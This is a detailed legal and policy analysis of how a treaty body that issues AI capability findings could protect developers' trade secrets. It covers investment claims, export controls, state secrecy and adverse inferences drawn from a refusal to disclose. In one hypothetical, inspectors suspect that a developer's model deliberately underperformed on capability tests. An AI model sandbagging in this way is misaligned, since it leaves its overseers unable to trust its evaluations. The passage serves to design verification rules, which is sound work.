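The same reasoning would apply to the middle group if the regulator used the data to assess a rival's product in a way the earlier law had not allowed. But Monsanto could not block the disclosure in advance, because it could claim compensation afterwards. Later compensation is of little help to a company whose secret is most valuable while no rival has it.

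Suppose State X followed the same approach, promised complete secrecy in January, and changed its law in July to let the finding body publish compute ranges. Firm A could claim compensation if the body published the range for a run the firm had reported in March, but not for one the firm reported in August. State X could avoid this by deciding, before the body collects any data, what the body may publish.

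Under the 1978 rules, American pesticide law also often allowed a later applicant to rely on an earlier company's data if the applicant offered to pay. An arbitrator set the price if the two could not agree. The finding body could use a similar procedure if Firm B wanted to rely on Firm A's safety tests.

### xAI's case against California

xAI's challenge to California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, applies the reasoning in *Monsanto* to AI. The law has no exception for trade secrets, as Hattingh points out. Monsanto gave up its data in return for permission to sell pesticides, while xAI had already released models when California passed the law, which covers models released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen the claim. But xAI must also show that the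 required summary would reveal a trade secret, and the law does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be.

xAI also argues that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish a statement. American courts generally let governments require factual, uncontroversial disclosures, and Sokhansanj warns that xAI's argument could threaten many other transparency laws if it succeeded. Firm A would have less use for the argument against a confidential request, which does not make it say anything in public.

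When Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law in March, he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but xAI needed to show it was likely to win. He also accepted that xAI could sue before California tried to enforce the law, because the state had not ruled out enforcement, as PPC Land explains. Firm A might also be able to challenge a disclosure law before the finding body makes its first request.

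xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a summary of the case by a group that follows AI policy, expected a ruling from the appeals court before the end of the year. That ruling will concern only whether the law should be suspended while the main case continues.

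A victory for xAI would not settle whether State X may collect the same information in confidence. Sokhansanj notes that a property claim is less likely to succeed against laws that send information to regulators or let developers redact trade secrets. A trade secret keeps most of its value if only inspectors read it, but loses all of it once published.

### Claims by foreign investors

Many investment treaties let foreign investors claim compensation from a government before an arbitral tribunal. Firm A could not ordinarily use such a treaty against its own government, but its foreign shareholders might be able to. They could point to a claim against Canada over undersea survey data, brought under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), the USMCA's predecessor. The claimants, Theodore Einarsson and his two sons, are American citizens who own Geophysical Service Incorporated (GSI),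 a Canadian company that surveyed the seabed and licensed the results to oil and gas companies.

Canadian regulations required Geophysical Service Incorporated (GSI) to submit its data. In their notice of claim, in Transnational Dispute Management's *Geophysical Service Incorporated (GSI) v Canada* (2018), the investors say that GSI would not have done so without those regulations and various representations by Canada. They accuse Canada of disclosing the data to third parties without paying GSI, according to *Einarsson v. Canada*, a summary by the United Nations trade body UNCTAD. An Alberta court had ruled against GSI. The investors' written case quotes the court as saying that the regulatory regime had "confiscated" the data.

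In its *Statement of Defence*, Canada replies that its disclosure rules were decades old and that the investors knew about them. If that is right, GSI resembles Monsanto after 1978, when Monsanto knew the rules and submitted its data anyway. The investors can answer that GSI had no real choice, since it had to submit the data to do its surveys. Firm A could make the same argument about an agreement that lets it train models only if it opens its files.

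The case has produced no known award, and the Government of Canada's page on the dispute, *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson*, still listed it as active in May 2026. According to the page, the investors claim US$534.4 million, and the tribunal heard the case in Calgary in March 2025. Lachmann (2023), in *Einarsson v Canada and Data as Asset in Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, considers the treatment of data as a protected investment the most novel part of the dispute. A ruling would not bind other tribunals, although lawyers would cite it.

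If the finding body leaked Firm A's method, the firm's shareholders would also have to show that State X was responsible for what an international organisation's staff had done. State X could reply that it had sent the file in confidence and had no control over the leak. The Einarssons do not have this problem, because Canada's own regulators released GSI's data.

### Article 78 of the EU's AI Act

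Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. The protection does not extend to disclosures that European trade secrets law exempts, such as those made to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary to assess risk or exercise their powers. They must also secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

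Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce requests for information from providers of general-purpose AI models. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover information obtained through both requests and evaluations.

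If a developer sells in Europe, the Commission could therefore obtain much of the evidence that the finding body wants, but passing it on is more difficult. Article 78 allows the EU to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, provided they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, and the finding body would not be such a regulator. The EU could solve this by joining the new agreement, since treaties it concludes bind its institutions and prevail over ordinary EU legislation.

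The deletion rule could also hinder later reviews. If the finding body deleted Firm A's logs after issuing its finding, a panel reviewing that finding a year later would have no logs to check. The agreement should therefore list review as one of the purposes for which the body holds the data, and set a date by which reviews must end.

### What a new treaty would have to add

Existing law mostly restrains national governments and dishonest competitors, so a treaty that created a finding body would need rules of its own.

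| Gap in existing law | What the treaty would have to provide |
|---|---|
| TRIPS and trade agreements do not bind the finding body | The body itself must keep the data secret and may use them only to make and review capability findings |
| Article 39.3 covers medicines and agricultural chemicals, and Article 39.2 covers only trade secrets | Protection extends to all confidential developer data |
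| States disagree about "unfair commercial use" | Inspectors may reuse general testing skills, but a developer that relies on a rival's results must pay for them |
| TRIPS does not protect a company from its own government | Each state owes the same duties to domestic and foreign developers |
| The USMCA exception covers national regulators | Member states treat the body's requests as requests from their own regulators |
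| EU law permits sharing only with other countries' regulators | The body counts as an authorised recipient and meets the standard in Article 78 |
| Compensation can depend on what a company expected when it submitted data | The treaty lists what the body may publish, and later changes apply only to data submitted after them |
| A leak by the body may leave a company with nobody to sue | Developers can claim directly against the body, which pays from a common fund |

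These clauses would bind only the states that accepted them. If State Z did not accept them, it would keep its rights under TRIPS and could still complain about the treatment of its companies in State X. The member states should therefore have their own regulators collect the data from State Z's companies, under laws that authorise the transfer and require secrecy. If State Z belonged to the USMCA, this would keep the request within that agreement's exception. It would also make it hard to argue that the transfer was dishonest under TRIPS.

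The common fund would be the hardest clause to negotiate, because the members would have to pay for mistakes by staff they do not control. The fund would also be worth little to Firm A if the firm had to prove every step of a leak. Suppose a leak would cost Firm A $500 million, and the firm has a one in five chance of proving it. When a leak occurs, the promise of full compensation is then worth $100 million to the firm. The treaty could improve those odds by sharing the burden of proof, as American law does for chemical inspections. If that raised the chance to one in two, the promise would be worth $250 million. The members would have to accept sometimes paying for a discovery that Firm B had made on its own.

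## When a company's secret becomes a state secret

A treaty could pay Firm A for a leak, but State X may have taken over part of the decision about whether to release Firm A's secrets, especially if Firm A is a national champion. A national champion is a company that a government supports because it expects the company's success to serve national goals. The state may own the champion, as Brazil owned the company that hid its centrifuges at Resende, or only buy from it and defend it abroad.

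A government can take control of a company's secret by four routes, which differ in who can still agree to disclosure.

| Route | How it works | Who can consent to disclosure | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials mark the information as a government secret | The government alone | The freedom to publish it or discuss it with staff who lack clearance |
| Export control | The developer needs a licence to share technology with foreigners | The developer, if the government grants a licence | Foreign customers, and the help of its own foreign staff |
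| State-secrets and technology-protection law | Statutes or court rules restrict certain evidence or data | Usually the developer, with official approval; for state secrets, the government alone | The use of its own evidence in court or before a foreign body |
| Ownership or procurement contracts | The government acts as shareholder or customer | The developer, within the limits of the contract or the shareholder's rights | Bargaining power, and sometimes rights in work the government paid for |

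### Classification

Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs most American classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls. They ordinarily could not classify a score that Firm A obtained on its own machines with its own money. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes them secret no matter who produces them.

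The government's own tests of a company's model are easier to classify. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, requires agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model performed. Developers join the scheme voluntarily, and the order provides for nondisclosure and intellectual property protection when they give the government access.

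Other parts of American testing also became less public that summer. Senator Budd's office (2026) released his letter responding to reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its findings. He asked the administration to allow publication where possible, and praised the centre's public reports on security flaws in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for reviewing new models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It is unclear whether the reason was national security.

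If State X adopted similar rules, Firm A could publish its own score of 78% while State X classified the 84% that government testers obtained with better tools. State Y would then see only the score below the trigger, and neither Firm A nor State X would have published anything false.

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, applies to information regardless of who owns it. It covers matters that affect national security and interests, including science and technology, once officials have designated them as secret. A Chinese developer's test score could therefore become a state secret even if the government had played no part in the test. The developer would then need official approval before giving the score to foreigners.

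### Export control

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that, to comply, the company was switching off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

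The Commerce Department used its power to require export licences. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls two features of the order novel. The department appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier rules had covered the model's weights. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised in three opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers.

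On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) quotes the withdrawal letter.

An inspector from State Y is also a foreign national, so under an order like this one she could not test Firm A's model without a licence, even in Firm A's own building and at its invitation. Foreign engineers at Firm A could not help her either. State X could therefore halt an inspection for weeks without classifying any documents.

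A rule that took effect on 19 November removed the American export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The classification came from a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The announcement from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that wrote to Anthropic about its models, describes the rule as a measure on remote access to chips and does not mention weights. The change offers developers limited reassurance, because the June order rested on other legal powers, which the department could use again.

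China has used export controls to influence what its technology companies may sell. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) recounts that after President Trump threatened in 2020 to ban TikTok in the United States unless an American company bought its business there, China added algorithms to its list of controlled exports. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, would therefore need Beijing's permission to transfer the covered algorithms to a buyer.

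On 16 October 2026 China proposed much broader limits. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

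- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable values that include its weights);
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage.

No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached the compute threshold, but four had reached the parameter threshold. The licences would cover weights, key saved copies, source code, architecture and training techniques, which make up most of what the finding body wants from Firm A besides its scores. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover the use of AI services through websites and programming interfaces. Foreign evaluators could still test a Chinese developer's public products, but the controls would apply if they asked for evidence that testing those products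 cannot provide.

The public consultation ended on 15 November. Two days later the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) still described the bans and licences as proposals, but noted that a temporary duty to register exports had applied since 16 October. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or passes control of it to a foreign owner. Inspection is not one of these cases, but the commerce ministry can add others by notice. A developer would probably ask the ministry before showing an inspector its architecture.

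The draft exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk observes that this gives developers a reason to release large models before the rules are final. Doing so keeps the weights out of state control, but the developer can no longer claim them as a trade secret.

### Secrets in court and protected data

The American government can keep evidence out of a lawsuit by invoking the state secrets privilege, even if both parties are private companies. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a private party can neither claim this privilege nor waive it. If State X had the same rule and Firm A challenged a halt in that state's courts, State X could exclude the logs Firm A needed to show that the finding was wrong.

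Other American laws help a company protect its secret while letting it keep ownership. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal a trade secret to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors accused him of copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while he had ties to two Chinese technology companies.

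China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A finding body is neither, but a cautious developer would want a ruling before sharing data with one. The October draft would extend state control from sensitive data to the models trained on them. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, China would ban exports of large models trained on "core data", its most sensitive category. Exporting models trained on "important data" would require a licence, with exceptions for data that the public can lawfully obtain and, under several further conditions, for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1%. These rules could apply even when a developer exports only the weights and the data stay in China.

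### Ownership and contracts

A government that buys from a developer can restrict what the developer discloses. A standard clause in American defence contracts forbids the contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract without written approval, with exceptions such as information already in the public domain. If Firm A adapted its model for State X's defence ministry under such a clause, it might need the ministry's permission to show inspectors how the adapted version performed.

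A developer that loses the government's goodwill can lose much more than one contract. In 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. That dispute was about how models are used, but a developer that depends on government contracts might hesitate to show inspectors a file that the government wants kept secret.

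Shares can bring influence too. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained a board seat. China can also block the sale of a company in which the state owns no shares. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore. ChinaTalk recounts that Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. The new registration duty covers foreign takeovers of listed technology, so the government no longer has to rely only on its power to review investments.

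### How State X could protect its champion

Suppose the finding body copied the OPCW's rule that the inspected state decides how secret its own information is. State X would then control how others handle evidence about Firm A, even though a halt would put at risk the tax revenue, exports and military advantage the firm may bring it. State X could mark a decisive file as secret and cite national security while formally keeping to the agreement. Other states could not check this reason without seeing the file, so they would struggle to distinguish a pretext from a real security concern.

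Under the OPCW's rules, a secrecy mark mostly controls how inspectors store and share a document they have already seen, so it would not stop them from concluding that Firm A's model had reached 80%. The mark would protect State X if it also let the state withhold the file from the inspectors or the score from other states.

In one case, Firm A wants to publish its model's score of 62% to reassure customers who fear a halt. State X forbids publication because it does not want State Y to learn that its best developer is so far below the score that triggers a halt. The secrecy hides no breach, but State Y may suspect one and urge Firm B to train faster. In a second case, the model scores 85%, and Firm A's directors want to publish because the result worries them. State X can forbid publication in the same words, but this time the ban hides the fact that training should have stopped.

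State X's legal grounds would depend on which country it was. Under American law, classification would probably not apply if Firm A had run the test itself. Export control would fit a bare score poorly, because American law defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of something. Test logs that reveal how to get the best performance from the model fit that definition better. Under Chinese law, officials could designate the score itself a state secret if they thought its disclosure would harm national security.

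The other case is harder to detect, because Firm A and State X want the same thing. Firm A's model scores 84% on AI research tasks, and Firm A asks State X to classify the result before inspectors see it. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But an official who wants to protect Firm A can usually point to a legitimate reason too, since the score would interest any rival's intelligence service.

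State X's help would also have drawbacks for Firm A, which might have to take foreign researchers off the project and could no longer show the result to customers or investors. The June order is an example of what can happen when a government treats a model as a matter of national security. Anthropic's customers lost access to two products on the evening the letter arrived, and Bove notes that the risk of another intervention could hurt the company's planned share sale. A developer might therefore accept a short halt rather than ask State X for help, but it might still ask if it expected to lose its lead for good.

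### Why a state may have good reason for secrecy

State X's concern can also be genuine, because some results are dangerous in themselves. According to public reports, the unrestricted Anthropic models found unknown software flaws and wrote code to exploit them, and Mayer Brown accepts that this gave the American security claim a factual basis. If the finding body tested a model on the same tasks, the logs might contain a working attack on State X's power grid. Such logs would be hazardous, so Firm A's consent to publication would not be enough. China's commerce ministry gives similar reasons for its October draft, including the risk that non-state actors could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure.

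Inspectors from a rival state also pose an espionage risk. The CIA penetrated earlier inspection teams in Iraq, and State X would assume that State Y's intelligence service might try the same at Firm A. The Ding case shows that someone with ordinary staff access can copy valuable files. An inspector would have less access and more supervision than an engineer, but when she went home, her government would want to know what she had seen.

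A rival can also learn from a model's answers, through distillation, without taking any files. In April 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to build its model. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These are accusations by interested parties, but they explain why State X might want to control even the answers a model gives in a test.

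Those figures also suggest that an inspection carries little risk. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would produce 1,000 answers, compared with the roughly 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged. Each answer might be long and unusually valuable to a rival, but Firm A could remove most of the risk by keeping the full answers on site.

The June order also shows why other states should not accept every security claim on trust. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company found that the demonstrated technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders could not tell whose assessment was right, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the risk and the government may have known more than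 it disclosed.

A security interest of this kind usually justifies restricting who sees the evidence and where they see it. It is a much weaker reason to keep the finding body from learning whether the model reached the trigger, because a yes-or-no answer contains no attack code or training method. A "yes" might still show State Y how advanced State X's industry is, but State X accepted that disclosure when it joined an agreement whose purpose is to establish whether models have reached the trigger.

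### Remedies for misuse of the state's mark

The finding body could require separate marks for commercial and security claims. Firm A would mark its trade secrets and could lift those marks itself. State X would mark what it considered a security matter and give a category, a reason and an end date. Suppose a 40-page test report has ten pages with only a commercial mark, three with only a security mark and two with both. If Firm A agrees to publication, the body can publish 35 pages and the other five stay closed. If there were only one type of mark and the state controlled it, all 15 marked pages would stay closed until State X agreed.

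Separate marks work less well if a government sees commercial strength as a matter of national security. ChinaTalk sorts the controls in the October draft by whether they mainly protect intellectual property or state security, but it also quotes President Xi Jinping telling a 2020 study session that intellectual property protection bears on national security. The American government has mixed the two aims as well. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the June restrictions, he wrote that officials had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a broader aim than preventing cyberattacks. A government with this view could put a security mark on every page that Firm A marks as commercial.

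A relevance test would limit the effect of marking an item as a state secret. The finding body would decide whether it needs the item to answer one of the agreed questions about the model. If it does, State X could restrict how inspectors see the item but could not withhold the answer. For logs that contain attack code, State X might propose inspectors from neutral states or a protected computer that releases only the score. The finding body would have to accept any method that answered the question reliably. It could still misjudge what it needs, and it could not force State X to grant inspectors access.

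The developer could also have a right to be heard. In American criminal cases over trade secret theft, a court must let the owner explain under seal why the information should remain confidential before it orders disclosure. The finding body could give Firm A a similar opportunity to argue for disclosure, so that it could report that it was willing to release its results but State X had stopped it. Anthropic had no such hearing before the June order took effect. It called at the time for a process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". But a developer that relies on its government for contracts or export licences may be afraid to contradict it in front of foreign officials.

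| Remedy | If State X overrules a willing Firm A | If Firm A and State X both want secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate marks | Other states can see that only State X objects | State X can add a security mark to everything Firm A wants to hide |
| Relevance test | State X must still let inspectors answer the question | The same duty applies, so agreement between the two does not help them |
| Right to be heard | Firm A can challenge State X's reasons, if it dares | Nobody in the room has a reason to object |

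The relevance test is the most useful of the three because it is the only one that deals with collusion. Separate marks are still worth having, since they take little effort and prevent State X from presenting its own objection as Firm A's. Both work better if State X has to list the categories it considers sensitive before the inspectors test a model, so that it cannot wait for the score and then raise a security concern. It would have to choose between hiding the scores of all its developers' models, including those it would like to publish, and hiding none.

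Export control needs a separate solution, because an order like the one in June could stop an inspection before anyone had marked a page. Each member state could issue a standing licence that gives inspectors on an agreed list access to models and documents at the developer's site. State X could object to a particular inspector before the visit, but it could suspend the licence only by notifying the finding body and offering another way to complete the test within a fixed time. The licence would also need to cover Firm A's foreign engineers, because otherwise the only people who know how to run the model might be barred from using it.

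## Drawing conclusions from a developer's refusal to disclose

Suppose State X has issued this licence and the inspectors have tested Firm A's model, which scored 76%. They suspect that the model deliberately underperformed, so they ask for the logs of Firm A's own tests. Firm A refuses, saying that the logs would reveal the tools and instructions that bring out the model's best work. This explanation is plausible, but Firm A would probably also give it if the logs showed a score of 88%.

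The finding body could draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion of fact against a party because that party withheld evidence it could have produced. Here it would conclude that the logs probably show a score higher than 76%. The reasoning is that someone who holds a document that would clear her usually produces it. The finding body could also respond in four other ways, with different effects.

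| Response | What the finding body does | Effect on its conclusion about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | Treats the refusal as evidence that the logs are unfavourable | The model is more likely to have reached 80%, though other evidence may outweigh this |
| Reversed burden of proof | Requires Firm A to show that the model is below 80% | Firm A loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
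| Decision on the facts available | Fills the gap with the best information from other sources | It could go either way |
| Fine for non-cooperation | Punishes the refusal | None |
| Finding of "unable to verify" | Reports that it cannot answer the question | None, although the agreement may attach consequences |

Lawyers sometimes confuse an adverse inference with a reversed burden of proof. An adverse inference changes the balance of the evidence, whereas the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the evidence about the model is evenly balanced, Firm A wins when the finding body bears the burden and loses when Firm A bears it, even though the evidence is the same.

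A party can also feel pressure to respond while the legal burden of proof stays with the other side. Just Security explains that a party facing persuasive evidence is more likely to lose if it does not respond, which some scholars call the "tactical" burden of proof. Firm A would be in this position if the inspectors had retrained a copy of the model and its score had jumped to 88%.

### When a refusal counts as evidence

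International tribunals tend to look for the same four conditions before drawing an adverse inference, although they share no single code on the subject: the party holds the evidence, the evidence is relevant, someone has asked for it, and the excuse for withholding it is inadequate. *Canada* (1999), a ruling by the WTO's appeals body, collects some of the older authorities. In one, a claims commission set up by the United States and Mexico held that it could consider an unexplained failure to produce evidence "peculiarly within the knowledge" of one side.

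The International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many commercial arbitrators follow, set out a procedure for applying these conditions. A party that wants a document must describe it, explain why it matters and give reasons for thinking the other side has it. The arbitrators may infer that the document is unfavourable to the other side if that side neither objects in time nor gives a satisfactory explanation for withholding it, or if it disobeys an order to produce it. Commercial confidentiality is a valid objection only if the arbitrators find it compelling. They can also ask an independent expert, sworn to secrecy, to read the document and report on whether the objection is justified.

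In the Canadian case, the WTO's appeal judges assumed that Canada had the information because Canada had never claimed otherwise. Firm A, however, might not have the records it is asked for. If it never kept logs of a test, its failure to produce them shows only poor record-keeping. The facility agreement should therefore list the records that Firm A must keep, so that a missing log is itself a breach.

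Whether the requested material is relevant depends on the agreed questions about the model. The logs bear on whether the model was performing as well as it could. Firm A's customer list does not, so a refusal to hand it over would mean nothing. The request also has to be specific, because Firm A would have many innocent reasons to refuse a request for "all documents about the model" but few to refuse one for "the logs of the March tests on the suite."

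The hardest condition to judge is whether the excuse is adequate, because Firm A would lose something if its logs reached Firm B. Three international cases show how judges have treated such excuses.

### Secrecy as an excuse before international tribunals

In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, had to rule with evidence missing on both sides. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and Albania denied knowing about them.

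The Court held that Albania's control over its waters did not make it responsible or shift the burden of proof. But because this control meant Britain could seldom get direct evidence, the Court let it rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as its inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire at passing ships. The Court's experts estimated that the minelayers would have needed at least two hours and come within about 500 metres of the shore in places. The experts also sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers saw and heard it clearly. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying.

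Albania, in turn, complained that the warships had been spying on its coastal defences. The Court asked Britain for the ships' orders. Britain's representative refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court decided that it could not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from those supported by the events. The ships had not fired or reacted with hostility after hitting the mines, and the Court accepted that observing the defences after the explosions was a reasonable precaution.

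The Court was generous to Britain, because part of the innocent explanation for the orders came from the representative who was withholding them. But the two rulings are consistent. The Court drew a conclusion against Albania because many independent facts supported that conclusion, while the facts it had about the British ships did not suggest that the orders were sinister. A refusal by Firm A would likewise be stronger evidence if compute records and test results already supported the conclusion drawn from it.

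Secrecy was also an issue when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. The best inside evidence was the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, where Yugoslavia's political and military leaders met. Serbia gave the minutes to the war crimes tribunal in The Hague in 2003 but, citing national security, blacked out many pages in the public version. The tribunal's judges and lawyers could read the hidden passages, and people who had seen them called them incriminating, according to History News Network's *Court ruled for Serbia in genocide case without seeing full war archive*.

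The International Court of Justice, which heard Bosnia's case separately, never saw those passages. Bosnia asked the Court to order Serbia to produce the full minutes, but the Court declined. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, recalled in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the Court thought it already had enough evidence. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia had committed it.

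Al-Khasawneh (2007), in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, argued that the minutes could well have shown what Serbia intended and which forces it was responsible for. The Court's Statute lets it call for documents and requires it to formally note any refusal. Instead, the Court noted Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions, but drew none. In his view, the Court should have shifted the burden of proof to Serbia or allowed freer use of inference. Allowing freer inference follows *Corfu Channel*, but shifting the burden goes further, since that case left it unchanged.

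The majority's approach makes it easy to withhold evidence. Since the Court never asked for the pages, it never had to decide whether national security justified withholding them, and Serbia never had to refuse the Court directly. The case also shows why a panel reviewing a capability finding would need the same access to Firm A's logs that the inspectors had.

The WTO case is closer to Firm A's situation because the excuse was business confidentiality. Brazil accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of its regional aircraft. The panel asked Canada for the terms on which its export credit agency had financed a deal with the airline ASA. Canada refused, arguing that Brazil had not yet made a case that needed an answer and that the panel's rules for protecting business secrets were inadequate.

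The appeal judges rejected both of Canada's reasons for refusing. A panel may need information to judge how strong the complaint is, and a party cannot decide that question for itself. On confidentiality, Canada had proposed the protective rules, and the panel had made only one change, at Brazil's request. Canada had also asked the appeal judges to use the same rules. Although the text says only that a member "should" answer, the judges held that Canada had a legal duty to do so, because otherwise any party could take control of the fact-finding.

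The WTO's appeal judges also held that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal to disclose, as a logical conclusion and not as a punishment. This panel had chosen not to draw one because Brazil had offered too little evidence that the loan's terms were better than the market's. The judges wrote that they might well have drawn the inference themselves, but they found no legal error in the panel's decision. Brazil lost on this point but remained free to bring a new complaint.

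In all three cases, a party withheld a secret document and the judges did not hold the refusal against it. Firm A's lawyers would therefore advise that refusing carries little risk. An agreement could increase that risk by stating when the finding body should draw an inference from a refusal. The WTO already does this for one class of subsidy dispute. Under its rules, panels "should draw adverse inferences from instances of non-cooperation" after an official has advised on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard each party tried to comply.

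### Facts available in anti-dumping cases

Trade officials who investigate dumping regularly ask companies for information that rivals would like to have. An exporter dumps goods when it sells them abroad for less than their normal value, usually the price it charges at home. Before an importing country can impose an extra duty, its investigators ask the exporter for its prices and costs. Local competitors usually start the case and take part in it.

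The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires investigators to keep information confidential if the supplier shows good cause, unless the supplier permits disclosure. The supplier must normally provide a summary that gives the other parties a reasonable understanding of the substance. If the investigators think that a claim of secrecy is unjustified and the supplier will not release even a summary, they may disregard the information unless other sources show that it is correct. If Firm A offered a favourable test result but would not let even the assessors see how it had obtained the score, the finding body could similarly give the result no weight.

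If a company withholds necessary information or seriously impedes the investigation, officials may decide on the facts available. They must first have warned the company that they could do this, and if they reject any evidence, they must tell the company why and let it explain. When they rely on secondary sources, such as its competitors' complaint, they should use "special circumspection" and, where practicable, check the claims against independent sources such as published price lists and customs returns. The agreement also accepts that a company that does not cooperate may get a worse result than one that does.

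This method requires the finding body to use its best estimate, which need not be the worst case. Suppose Firm A refuses to let inspectors test its model. From outside estimates of the training compute and similar models' scores, assessors expect it to score between 70% and 84%, most likely 77%. On the facts available, the finding body would use 77% and conclude that the model had probably not reached the trigger. If it drew an adverse inference, it might instead choose a figure nearer the top of the range, reasoning that Firm A would have disclosed a low score. The agreement should specify which method the finding body may use, because the two could lead to opposite findings in a case like this.

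When a company refuses to disclose information, officials can estimate the price of its steel more reliably than the capability of its AI model. Many companies buy and sell steel, so officials can find comparable prices. But a new AI model may differ from every earlier model in ways that only its developer knows, particularly if the developer has discovered a better training method.

### When inspectors cannot verify

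The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can act on a state's refusal to disclose without deciding what the refusal conceals. Paragraph 19 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972) allows the IAEA's Board of Governors to find that the Agency "is not able to verify" that a state has not diverted nuclear material. The Board can then report the matter to the United Nations Security Council and take other measures under the Agency's Statute, such as cutting off nuclear assistance.

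The Board does not have to show that any material is missing, but it must consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Under paragraph 18, it can also demand urgent action, even during a dispute about the matter. A state can take most disputes about its safeguards agreement to arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19, so it cannot use arbitration to delay the Board.

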